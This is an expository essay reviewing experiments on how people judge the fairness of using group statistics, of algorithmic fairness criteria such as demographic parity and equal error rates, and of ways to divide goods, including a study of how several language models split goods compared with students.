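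The fifth study had its 348 participants do both tasks. They first estimated the chance that a man, or a woman, who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. After some trivia questions, they judged person X's statement about the doctor.

| | Average estimate | Implied by people's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Man who performed surgery is the doctor | 86% | 88% |
| Woman who performed surgery is the doctor | 78% | 72% |
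| Man who spoke to air traffic control is the pilot | 90% | 94% |
| Woman who spoke to air traffic control is the pilot | 68% | 63% |

People used sex in their estimates. Cao and colleagues stress how close the answers come to Bayes' rule, but the gap between the man and the woman was smaller than the rule implied, at 8 points instead of 16 for the doctor and 22 instead of 31 for the pilot. For the doctor, most of the shortfall arose because people put the woman's chances higher than their own figures implied. They may have been leaning towards equality or just updating imprecisely.

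After making these estimates, 79% of the participants in the fifth study still said that the man and the woman who performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They gave person X an average rating of 3.29. Even the participants who chose the lowest rating on all four scales estimated about 92% for the male pilot and about 81% for the female pilot. However, each participant judged either a man or a woman, so nobody had to give both estimates.

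The criticism was milder than in the first study, and the share who agreed with person X rose from 7% to 20%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the pilot task, which had made people think about base rates. Part of the original reaction was therefore probably base-rate neglect, the same error people make in mammogram problems, and the reminder reduced it.

People can also rely too heavily on group statistics. In earlier experiments, the same team described a charity that invites medical staff to an event solely according to whether they are doctors or nurses. Among nurses, or among doctors, sex therefore made no difference to the chance of an invitation. Yet participants rated a male nurse less likely to be invited than a female nurse (3.7 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale) and a female doctor less likely than a male doctor (4.4 against 6.2). The bias largely disappeared only when the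 researchers removed the statements about group differences and described each person individually. Accuracy and fairness both required participants to ignore sex here, and they didn't. A general suspicion of group statistics therefore has some practical value even for someone who cares only about accuracy, because people keep using them when they are no longer informative.

### Forbidden base rates

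In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) coined the term "forbidden base rate" for a statistic that a committed Bayesian would use without hesitation but that deeply offends a religious or political community. On their account, people sometimes ignore base rates because they think using them is morally wrong, not because they reason badly.

In one experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses a year in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some students also read that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk ones 85% white. Others read nothing about race, and a group added later read that the high-risk towns were 85% white. The students were classed as liberals, moderates or conservatives based on their earlier answers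 to a questionnaire about race relations.

Liberals who knew that the high-risk towns were mostly Black were the most likely to reject using the statistic to set insurance prices. On average, they rated their agreement that everyone should pay the same price at 6.6 out of 9, compared with 4.9 for moderates given the same description. Liberals were more willing to accept different prices when the high-risk towns were mostly white. Conservatives' answers did not depend on race in this way. Liberals were also the angriest at an executive who declined to insure the mostly Black towns.

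The students' reasons for objecting were almost purely moral. Liberals agreed more than the others that the company should not use the figures even if they were true, and that charging different prices would be wrong even if it was profitable. They were no more likely than the others to dispute the figures or claim that equal prices would earn more in the long run. Unlike the ratings of person X, these answers distinguish believing that the figures are false from believing that it is wrong to use them.

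In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues had people use a statistic before they learned that it was linked to race. The 330 participants played insurance agents quoting a price to a homeowner in a high-risk zone, where 1 house in 100 has a fire each year. Their accountants recommended either charging $1,000 in that zone, $200 in a medium-risk zone and $100 in a low-risk zone, or charging everybody $430. After quoting, some participants learned that the high-risk zone was 70% Black and the low-risk zone 10% Black, and could change their price. In this group, 27 of 52 liberals, 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives lowered it. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and moderates and conservatives together by $22. Eleven people raised their price, nine of them conservatives.

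Liberals who had used the statistic unknowingly also expressed more interest in attending African American cultural events and a rally for racial equality than liberals who never heard about race. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people reaffirm a value they feel they have betrayed. The effect was just as strong among people who had a chance to correct their price first.

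The refusal makes somebody else pay more. At a uniform $430, the owner in the high-risk zone saves $570, while the owner in the low-risk zone pays an extra $330.

### Whether these judgements can serve as a standard

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics*, Jack Cao sees hypocrisy in his results, which he says suggest that people live further from their values than they might think. If so, a survey of how people think lenders should decide and a record of how people decide as lenders would support different standards, and a designer would have to choose one. But people's failure to follow a norm does not show that the norm is wrong. Estimating a probability also differs from acting on it. Someone can believe that a man in scrubs is more likely than a woman in scrubs to be a doctor and still think it right to address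 both as "doctor".

Participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, asked 574 people whether Jonathan or Elizabeth was the doctor. Most said both were equally likely, but most also associated Jonathan with "doctor" in a test of how quickly they paired names with professions. If people conceal their real views, surveys exaggerate the opposition to group statistics. Yet quick associations can reflect familiarity with a stereotype more than belief in it. And in the 2018 studies, people had all the time they wanted and openly wrote down unequal probabilities, so a wish to look unprejudiced can't be the whole explanation.

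Cao and colleagues suggest that participants may have been consistent, applying Bayes' rule to person X as well as to the surgeon. A sexist and a feminist statistician might both say that the man is more likely to be the doctor. If listeners think that sexists outnumber feminist statisticians five to one, and that both are equally likely to say it, the odds that the speaker is a sexist are five to one. Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for why person X seemed both unfair and unintelligent. It would also mean that the ratings measure distrust of the speaker and are weak evidence of whether the statistic is fair to use.

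People might suspect an algorithm of less prejudice than a person. Bigman and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, because they attributed less prejudice to it. But Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found in four studies with 1,252 people that participants attributed more sexism to algorithms. Until somebody reconciles these results, we can't assume that a low rating for a person's decision also applies to an algorithm that makes the same decision, or the reverse.

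The most favourable interpretation of lay judgement is that people are defending a rule that individuals should not be treated according to their group's average. An applicant from group B who would repay her loan did not cause other members' defaults, but a higher interest rate would make her pay for them. The law sometimes adopts this rule. Cao and Banaji note that American courts have rejected the use of base rates to determine guilt, and that the European Union has banned insurance premiums that depend on sex. If people still hold the rule after reflection, their objection deserves weight even when the statistic is accurate.

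Most people seem to allow exceptions to this rule, however. They tolerated the inference about butchers, and Tetlock's liberals objected less to neighbourhood averages when these did not count against Black residents. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers tested the rule directly in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, with a representative sample of 1,009 Americans. Participants chose between a tool for assessing defendants awaiting trial that took race into account and one that ignored it. With no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool. In a parallel version about sex, 65% preferred the sex-blind tool.

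Other participants first read that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go for the same offences. This makes the same number of arrests a weaker sign of danger in a Black defendant, so a race-blind tool overestimates his risk. After this short passage, average opinion was close to neutral. Computer scientists and practising lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

The passage covered accuracy as well as harm, and many who favoured using race cited better predictions. But Nyarko and colleagues also gave some participants only the share of defendants each tool would release. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released. When the race-based tool released fewer Black defendants than the race-blind tool, answers matched those of people who had received no information. Many people apparently object to using race because they assume it will hurt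 Black defendants.

People can also weigh this objection against other considerations, such as accuracy. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026), 261 people judged a company that chose between a perfectly accurate hiring algorithm that favoured men among equally skilled candidates and a less accurate one that did not. People admired the company for choosing the unbiased algorithm when 90% of that algorithm's hires had the required skills. At 60%, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant. In both cases, people condemned the company more for choosing the biased algorithm. Favouring men of equal skill differs somewhat from using an accurate statistic, so the experiment shows only that people will give up some accuracy for equal treatment, and that their approval of doing so has limits.

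Concern for disadvantaged groups is a coherent standard, but none of the four group criteria expresses it, because all four give the same result when the labels A and B are swapped. Tetlock's liberals judged differently depending on which group paid more. Writing their judgement as a condition would require specifying which group is disadvantaged, and people disagree about that. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that people of all political leanings rejected algorithms that favour historically privileged groups. In hiring, liberals rated algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives thought them as unfair as discriminatory ones. Part of the disagreement came from differing views about which groups, if any, had been marginalised in the past.

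## Which formal criteria people's choices match

Even if no formal criterion captures everything people object to, one may predict their judgements better than the others. To find it, researchers have asked people to compare algorithms, rules or ways of dividing goods, then checked which criterion their answers match. The results conflict, and much of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the studies showed people and what they asked them.

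### Matching people to criteria in twenty tests

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find the group criterion that best describes each person's judgements. Online participants read about an algorithm that predicts either which defendants will commit another crime or which patients will develop skin cancer. In each test, they saw the race, sex and true outcome of ten fictitious people, along with the predictions of two algorithms that made the same number of mistakes. They had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory, and why.

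Srivastava and colleagues compared the answers with four criteria. A positive prediction here means "will reoffend" or "high risk of cancer".

- Demographic parity: the same share of each group gets a positive prediction.
- Error parity: the algorithm is wrong equally often in each group.
- False discovery parity: the same share of each group's positive predictions is wrong, which is predictive parity counted in mistakes.
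- False negative parity: among people who have the outcome, the algorithm misses the same share of each group.

Here is a made-up test with two groups of five. Four people in group A and two in group B go on to reoffend.

| | Algorithm 1, group A | Algorithm 1, group B | Algorithm 2, group A | Algorithm 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled likely to reoffend | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
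| Wrong predictions | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Labelled, but did not reoffend | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Reoffended, but not labelled | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

Someone who follows demographic parity will tend to call algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it labels 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Someone who follows false negative parity will tend to call algorithm 1 more discriminatory, because it misses half of the reoffenders in group A and none in group B. Someone who follows error parity has no reason to call either algorithm more discriminatory.

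To draw conclusions from an answer, Srivastava and colleagues first measured how unequal each algorithm is by each criterion. If b is a group's rate, μ the average of the groups' rates and n the number of groups, the inequality is

I = 1/(2n) × Σ[(b/μ)² − 1].

For the shares that algorithm 2 labels, 60% and 20%, this gives 1/4 × [(1.5² − 1) + (0.5² − 1)] = 0.125. For algorithm 1 it gives 0. They then assumed that people usually, but not always, pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their own criterion:

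P(picks algorithm 2 | criterion) = e^(I₂) / (e^(I₁) + e^(I₂)).

In the example, the probability of picking algorithm 2 is 53% for a participant who follows demographic parity, 50% for error parity, 62% for false discovery parity and 38% for false negative parity. Before any answers, each criterion has a 25% probability of being the one the participant follows. If the participant picks algorithm 2, Bayes' theorem gives updated probabilities for the criteria of about 26%, 25%, 31% and 19%, in the same order.

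One answer reveals little about which criterion a person follows, so each participant took up to 20 tests. A program chose each new test from 9,262 possible ones to best separate the remaining criteria. In simulations, identifying a person's criterion took at least 600 tests when they were chosen at random. Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matching a criterion if that criterion's final probability was above 80%.

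Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of the 100 participants who judged crime predictions and 73% of the 100 who judged cancer predictions. No other criterion matched more than 4% in either scenario, and the remaining participants' choices matched none of the criteria. Srivastava and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that people would want equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Demographic parity matched the choices of similar shares of men and women, and of people with and without a degree. The participants were younger than the American population, though, and 74% were liberals.

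### An easy calculation or a preferred value

Demographic parity is the only one of the four candidate criteria that people can check without the true outcomes. In the example, they only have to compare 3 of 5 with 1 of 5. For the other criteria, they have to compare the predictions for ten people with what happened and divide by the right total. Demographic parity was also the rule that people understood best in comprehension tests by Saha and colleagues. Participants may therefore have done the easiest calculation, regardless of how morally important they thought it was.

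Their explanations fit this reading. A typical explanation from a participant whose choices matched demographic parity was "It expected only black females to reoffend", which doesn't mention who actually reoffended. But someone who thinks true outcomes are morally irrelevant could have written the same sentence.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to rule out ease of calculation as the explanation by displaying the rates for all four criteria next to each algorithm. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants for crime, which is good evidence that ease of calculation does not fully explain the crime result. For cancer it matched only 9 of 20, which they describe as a majority although it is less than half. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, from 73% to 45%. Displaying a rate also doesn't make it easy to understand. "The share of this group that gets a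 positive prediction" is a simpler idea than "the share of positive predictions in this group that are false".

In another version, Srivastava and colleagues removed demographic parity from the candidate criteria and added two others, again showing participants the rates. The choices of half of the 50 participants in the crime scenario and 52% of those in the cancer scenario now matched none of the candidates. They take this as support for demographic parity. The result suggests that many people were comparing predictions rather than errors, but it doesn't show why.

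In the same experiment, the best match for crime was now false positive parity, at 32%, which was not among the four original criteria. This criterion is met when the algorithm wrongly labels the same share of non-reoffenders in each group as dangerous, which amounts to equal opportunity for defendants. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned this error rate. An algorithm that labels more people in one group as dangerous will usually also label more of that group wrongly, so people who compare overall labelling rates will often give the same answers as people who compare false positive rates. A match therefore only identifies the closest criterion on the researchers' list.

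A better test would vary which figure is easier to see. Half the participants would see the share of each group that gets a positive prediction and have to work out the error rates case by case, while the other half would see the error rates and have to work out the shares. If participants follow whichever figure they are shown, they are saving effort. If they favour demographic parity in both halves, they probably value it. Checking whether each participant can calculate an error rate would also help, because someone who can but still disregards it has presumably decided that it doesn't matter.

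Such a test should include algorithms that differ in accuracy. The two algorithms always made the same number of mistakes, so participants never had to choose between a perfect algorithm with unequal shares and a worse one with equal shares. Critics use this case against demographic parity, and one participant raised it unprompted, asking "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues had people choose between overall accuracy and equal accuracy for men and women. One algorithm was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, another for 92% and 90%, and a third for 86% of both. People gave more weight to overall accuracy when a mistake could shorten a patient's life or add years in prison than when it concerned flu symptoms or bail. Even people who care about equality between groups will apparently accept less of it when mistakes are serious.

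### Surveys that favour other criteria

A year later, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (2020). They asked 502 online participants in the US to each compare two models for deciding which defendants get bail. Choosing between the models meant trading off two of four properties: equal accuracy, equal rates of bail, equal false positive rates, and not using race. A false positive here is a defendant who is refused bail but would have turned up for trial.

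In one pairing, the first model was 61% accurate for both Black and white defendants, but its false positive rate was 45% for one group and 24% for the other. The second model had a false positive rate of 35% for both groups, but was 79% accurate for one and 53% accurate for the other. Participants tended to prefer the second model, though in every pairing a fair number of people strongly preferred each side.

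Participants tended to call a model biased if it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, even if it granted bail to both groups at equal rates, as demographic parity requires. The only model that nearly everyone considered fair ignored race and granted bail to 65% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, so it fails demographic parity by a wide margin. Like Tetlock's liberals, these participants may have minded a gap less when it favoured the disadvantaged group, although the model's disregard of race probably also made it seem fairer.

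Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States, explaining four fairness criteria and asking them to choose one. The criteria were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and quantitative parity. Researchers seldom study quantitative parity, which requires equal numbers of favourable decisions however large the groups are. In the test by Saha and colleagues, choosing equal numbers counted as a mistake. The decisions in the survey were about hiring, a prize for the best employee and a school art award.

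The most popular choice was equalised odds in China, quantitative parity in France, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. Choices varied more by country than by sex or religion. Sasaki and colleagues relate the French result to affirmative action, but they admit that quantitative parity is the easiest rule to understand and was the first option on the list.

These doubts are serious because many respondents did not understand the rules. Sasaki and colleagues kept only those who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents, including only 241 French respondents. If all eight questions had four options, as the first one did, someone who guessed every answer would pass about 11% of the time, so lucky guessers could make up a good part of the French sample.

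Most respondents also changed their criterion from one decision to another. Depending on the country, 30% to 40% chose the same criterion for all three decisions, compared with the roughly 6% expected if they had chosen at random among the four. Many would probably have accepted several criteria, since respondents who rated each one separately found most of them appropriate in every scenario.

Some algorithms rank people instead of approving or refusing them. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) showed 480 Americans ranked lists of eight students, with scholarships ranging from $8,000 for the first student to $1,000 for the last. The students came from two groups, either Black and white or purple and yellow, and their grades were visible. Participants rated the fairness of several rankings that the researchers had built to score well or badly on two measures of group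 fairness. One, NDKL, measures whether each group has its proportional share of the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on, with more weight on the higher places. The other, ARP, compares how often each group comes out ahead across all pairs of students from different groups.

People wanted the ranking to follow the grades. In one case, all four students in one group had better grades than all four in the other, so ranking by grade gave the first group $26,000 and the second $10,000. This ranking got the worst possible score on both fairness measures, NDKL and ARP, yet participants rated it among the fairest. When different rankings scored better on the two measures, participants favoured the one with the better NDKL score more often (for groups of six and two, in 40 of 64 comparisons, against 22 for ARP), mainly because it followed the grades more closely.

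Race still made some difference. When the six students with better grades were Black and the other two were white, 92% of participants rated the ranking by grade as fair, compared with 70% when the races were swapped. The setting also favoured grades, because the instructions described merit scholarships. People may treat a prediction differently from a grade that a student has earned.

In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) asked 51 people whether they agreed with 12 statements expressing the ideas behind six fairness criteria. Respondents broadly supported ignoring sensitive attributes such as sex and having equal error rates, but they were divided on demographic parity when base rates differ. The sample is small, and agreeing with statements is less demanding than choosing between them, since a person can endorse two principles that no algorithm can satisfy together.

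### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys differ in what people saw and what they had to judge.

| | What people saw | What they judged | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Predictions and outcomes for ten people | Which algorithm is more discriminatory | Demographic parity |
| Harrison and colleagues | Two properties of each model, by race | How fair, biased and useful each model is, and which to use | Equal false positive rates, when set against equal accuracy |
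| Sasaki and colleagues | Explanations of four rules | Which rule is most appropriate | Different rules in different countries |
| Alkhathlan and colleagues | Students' groups, grades and awards | How fair a ranking is | Ranking by grade |
| Burda and van Otterloo | Statements of principle | Whether they agree | Ignoring sensitive attributes, and equal error rates |

People seem to rely on whatever information about merit or error is easy to see. They followed grades when these were listed next to the students' names, and false positive rates when Harrison and colleagues showed them the rates directly. In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, participants had to extract the error information themselves from what they were shown, and most judged by the predictions alone.

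The wording of the question probably matters too. In everyday English, discriminating means treating groups differently, and a difference in predictions is the most visible sign of that. Harrison and colleagues asked about bias and fairness separately and got different answers. Some participants considered a model unbiased because its false positive rate was the same for both races, but still unfair because the rate was so high. The word "discriminatory" may have led people to focus on equality between groups over other things they care about.

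The results also depend on which criteria participants were offered. In American legal scenarios, equal false positive rates did well whenever they were available, but the main experiment by Srivastava and colleagues did not include them. Harrison and colleagues left out equalised odds because it was hard to explain briefly. A survey can't show support for a criterion it leaves out, and the omitted criteria are often the complicated ones.

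These explanations remain guesses, because the surveys differ in all of these respects at once, and also in the decision being judged. Equal opportunity, in one form or another, has the broadest support. It fits the preference for equal false positive rates in the bail study, the support for equal error rates in hiring, and the most popular choice in Japan and the United States. Sasaki and colleagues also cite two smaller studies, one on child welfare and one on recruitment, in which people favoured the closely related equalised odds. Support for demographic parity seems to weaken when people can see a difference in qualifications, and it may depend on what they think caused that difference.

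### Splitting a loan

The criteria so far compare groups. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested criteria that compare individuals. In its scenario, a loan officer has $50,000, and two applicants have each asked for all of it. The officer can give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

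The three options correspond loosely to three definitions from computer science. One is the requirement that similar people get similar treatment. Another, meritocratic fairness, says that a worse candidate must never do better than a better one. The third, calibrated fairness, says that people should receive a good in proportion to their merit. (It is unrelated to the calibration of scores in the impossibility theorems.)

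In the first study, 200 people each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates and rated the fairness of each option. They rated the proportional split above the equal one for every pair. They also rated it above giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not clearly above it when they were 90% and 10% or 100% and 20%. People rated an equal split above giving everything to the better applicant only when the rates were 55% and 50%, so they seem to have considered the applicants "similar" only when their rates were very close.

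A second study with 1,800 people added the applicants' race. The proportional split again did best overall. But when the rates were far apart, people preferred giving everything to the better applicant over an equal split only if that applicant was Black. When the rates were 70% and 40%, they preferred the equal split over giving everything to the better applicant only if that applicant was white. Under all three definitions, race should make no difference.

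Saxena and colleagues conclude that people favour calibrated fairness. But the proportional split is also compatible with the other two definitions, so its popularity doesn't show that people reject them. The split also simplifies calibrated fairness, which in its original version compares how often each applicant repays when the other does not. If repayments are independent, these probabilities are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the better applicant gets about $38,900 instead of $31,800, a split that no participant rated.

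The result does show that people will give up money for a less one-sided division. If the repayment rate is the chance that an applicant repays in full, giving everything to the applicant with the 70% rate returns $35,000 on average, compared with about $29,500 for the proportional split and $27,500 for an equal split. People preferred the proportional split, which rewards merit without leaving one person with nothing. Banks usually either approve or refuse a loan, with no such middle option, so the finding may not apply to those decisions.

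### Envy, fair shares and equal value

Economists and computer scientists have a separate set of criteria for dividing goods that people value differently, such as the contents of a house among heirs. The example below comes from *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007). Three people, here called Ann, Ben and Clara, must share four goods that can't be cut up. The numbers are the value of each good to each person.

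| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Ben | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Clara | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

A division is equitable if everyone gets the same value, measured by their own valuations. Giving Ann good 3, Ben good 1 and Clara goods 2 and 4 is equitable because each person values their share at 45.

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's bundle. The equitable division is not envy-free, since Ann would get 50 from Clara's bundle and Ben would get 48 from Ann's, more than from their own bundles. The division is envy-free if Ann gets good 2, Ben gets good 3 and Clara gets goods 1 and 4, which gives them 47, 48 and 43 respectively.

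A division is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the value they place on all the goods together. Each person's values add up to 100, so each of the three needs at least 33⅓, and both divisions meet this threshold. If all goods are handed out and a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, an envy-free division is always proportional, because a person who values no other bundle above her own must value hers at least as highly as the average bundle, which is worth 1/n of the total. Giving each good to the person who values it most produces the highest total value, with 47 for Ann, 93 for Ben and 20 for Clara, but it is not proportional because Clara gets less than 33⅓.

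*The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) explains that theorists like envy-freeness and proportionality because neither requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Under either criterion, Ann only has to compare bundles by her own values. Equitability requires comparing satisfaction between people, because it treats a bundle worth 45 to Ann as equal to one worth 45 to Ben.

Herreiner and Puppe gave ten such problems to 267 students in Bonn, who chose the division they considered fairest. In most of the problems, the students had no stake in the outcome. In the problem above, 26.2% chose the equitable division, another 26.2% chose the envy-free one, and 9% chose the one with the highest total value.

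In a simpler problem, many students wasted a good for the sake of equality. One good was worth 49 to the first person and 47 to the second, another was worth 46 and 48, and a third was worth 5 to each. After the first two goods had gone to the people who valued them most, the first person had 49 and the second had 48. Giving the third good to either person would have made that person better off without harming the other, but 70.4% of the students threw it away. Another 23.2% gave it to the second person, for a result of 49 and 53. Throwing it away minimises inequality and also prevents envy, so this problem can't show which of the two the students cared about.

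Another problem isolated the effect of envy by including two divisions that both gave the three people 40, 52 and 52, only one of which was envy-free. Of the 216 economics students who saw the problem, 27.8% chose the envy-free division and 12.5% chose the other. Envy therefore has some influence even when both divisions give people the same values.

Equality usually has more influence, as long as people don't have to give up much for it. In a problem with 5 units of money to distribute, 55.1% of the students used the money to bring all three people to exactly 45, although the third person would still have preferred the first person's bundle. Only 12.7% chose an envy-free alternative in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. But when the options included giving everyone 45 or giving them 52, 48 and 51, half of the students chose the unequal division and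 9.3% chose the equal one. Most students apparently wanted people to get roughly the same, but would accept a small gap if it made everyone better off.

Herreiner and Puppe report in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* that comparisons of well-being between people also play the dominant role when people bargain over the goods themselves. Hosseini interprets these experiments as showing that people rank the criteria, considering envy only once equality and efficiency are settled. That fits the problem with two identical sets of values, but not the example with Ann, Ben and Clara, where as many students chose the envy-free division as chose perfect equality.

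### Asking the people who receive the goods

When goods can't be split, there is often no envy-free or proportional way to divide them. If two people want one painting, for example, one of them gets nothing. Theorists have therefore defined weaker criteria that can always be met. One of them, proportionality up to one good, lets a person receive less than a 1/n share, where n is the number of people, as long as a single extra good would make up the difference.

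*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a division meets only a weaker criterion. Each of the 150 participants played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers also varied whether participants knew what the others had received and how the others valued it.

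Which criterion seemed to matter depended largely on the question participants were asked. When they could swap shares, they were clearly happier with envy-free divisions than with divisions that were only proportional. When they were asked whether their share was acceptable, their answers did not differ reliably between the two. In statistical models, the size of a person's own share best predicted whether they accepted it, while the most they could gain by swapping best predicted whether they kept it. The swap question resembles the definition of envy-freeness and the acceptability question resembles that of proportionality, so each tends to favour the matching criterion.

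Participants accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that were proportional only up to one good. The difference was not statistically significant, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the weaker criterion may be the most useful in practice. But each version of the experiment produced only about 60 answers for each type of division, too few to reliably detect a gap of 7 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish that people find the two kinds of share equally acceptable.

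It is also doubtful that these answers are fairness judgements. When a swap would have benefited them at another pirate's expense, participants who knew only their own values made it 85% of the time, and those who also knew the others' values made it 72% of the time. An acceptable share is not necessarily fair either. One participant found his or her own share acceptable but remarked that "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew". The students in Bonn, who had nothing to gain in most problems, are a better guide to what people consider fair, and they cared more about equality.

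### Language models on the same problems

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested whether language models divide goods as those students did. They gave each problem from Bonn 100 times to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70b and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the results are mainly interesting for what they add about method.

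The models rarely proposed an equal division. In one problem, 32.6% of the students chose the division that gave everyone the same value. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In the problem with 5 units of money, 8% of GPT-4o's answers gave everyone exactly the same value, compared with 55.1% of the students' answers. The models more often proposed divisions that were envy-free or had a high total value.

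Hosseini and Khanna then let the models choose from a short list of divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one in more than 60% of its answers to every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70% for all but one problem. The other two models almost never picked it. So GPT-4o's and Claude's earlier answers reflected difficulty finding an equal division more than indifference to equality. The models' written explanations support this. The models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which seldom leads to equality, and often made mistakes when comparing values. Even when the instructions described GPT-4o as caring about inequality, it produced the most equal division only about 17% of the time.

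The same method would help explain the choices of the human participants in Srivastava and colleagues' study. Participants who are told to judge by error rates but still pick the algorithm with unequal predictions have trouble with the calculation, while those who can follow the instruction but go back to comparing predictions when free to choose are expressing a view about fairness.

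## What people weigh that the criteria leave out

In the 2019 experiment where demographic parity best matched people's judgements, participants saw what two algorithms had predicted, but not why outcomes differed between groups, which facts the algorithms used or whether a defendant could appeal. When other researchers have varied this kind of information while keeping the decisions the same, people's fairness ratings have often changed, although the group criteria give the same results.

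### Why the groups differ

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still want equal results when one group is harder for an algorithm to predict. Participants imagined a hospital that uses an algorithm to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, a model trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time, and Race A had three times as much training data. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final models from 1 to 7.

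| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy for both | 88% | 88% |
| Average accuracy for both | 83% | 83% |
| Difference kept | 88% | 78% |

The researchers varied the accuracies of the separate models and the amounts of data across 28 questions. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred final models that were equally accurate. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the final model that kept the difference.

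Someone might prefer this model to one with 83% for both because the latter makes predictions worse for Race A. Preferring it to one with 88% for both is stranger, since that model is just as accurate for Race A and ten points more accurate for Race B. The evidence for this second preference is also weaker, reaching even a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1) in only three of the four versions with unequal accuracies. When the more accurate group also had more data, as in the example above, the ratings of the three models did not differ significantly.

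Participants may accept a gap when one group is harder to predict. Tong and colleagues connect this to infra-marginality, which means that groups can differ in accuracy or error rates because risk is distributed differently within them, even if everyone faces the same standard. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves everyone above 50%. In one group, half of the applicants have a 90% chance and half have a 30% chance. In another, half have a 60% chance and half have a 30% chance. The bank's decisions will turn out right for 80% of the first group and 65% of the second. The gap comes from the approved applicants, because repayment is easier to predict for someone with a 90% chance than for someone with a 60% chance. To close it, the bank would have to make worse decisions about the first group or find out more about the second.

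Participants' ratings when the groups had different amounts of data give this explanation some support. If the more accurate group also has more data, the gap in accuracy may only reflect lopsided data collection. The other group is probably harder to predict if the more accurate group has less data. In that situation, participants rated keeping the difference significantly higher in three of four comparisons. However, Tong and colleagues did not report directly testing whether the two situations differed.

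They also suggest that participants anchored on the accuracies of the separate models and disliked departures from them. Anchoring would explain the preference for keeping the difference even if participants had no view about its causes, but it doesn't explain why the amount of data should matter.

Participants may also have doubted that 88% was attainable for Race B. If the best model for Race B alone reaches 78%, a promise of 88% looks suspicious, especially to people who know something about machine learning. Such doubt would also fit the data pattern, since a group with little data could plausibly gain from having more. Telling participants that the final model had already reached 88% for both races in testing would help separate disbelief from views about fairness.

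Most participants had technical training, so the general public might well answer differently. The researchers recruited through engineering mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 people whose answers they analysed rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. Another 295 people started the survey, but 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded the rest for answering too fast, too uniformly or too inconsistently.

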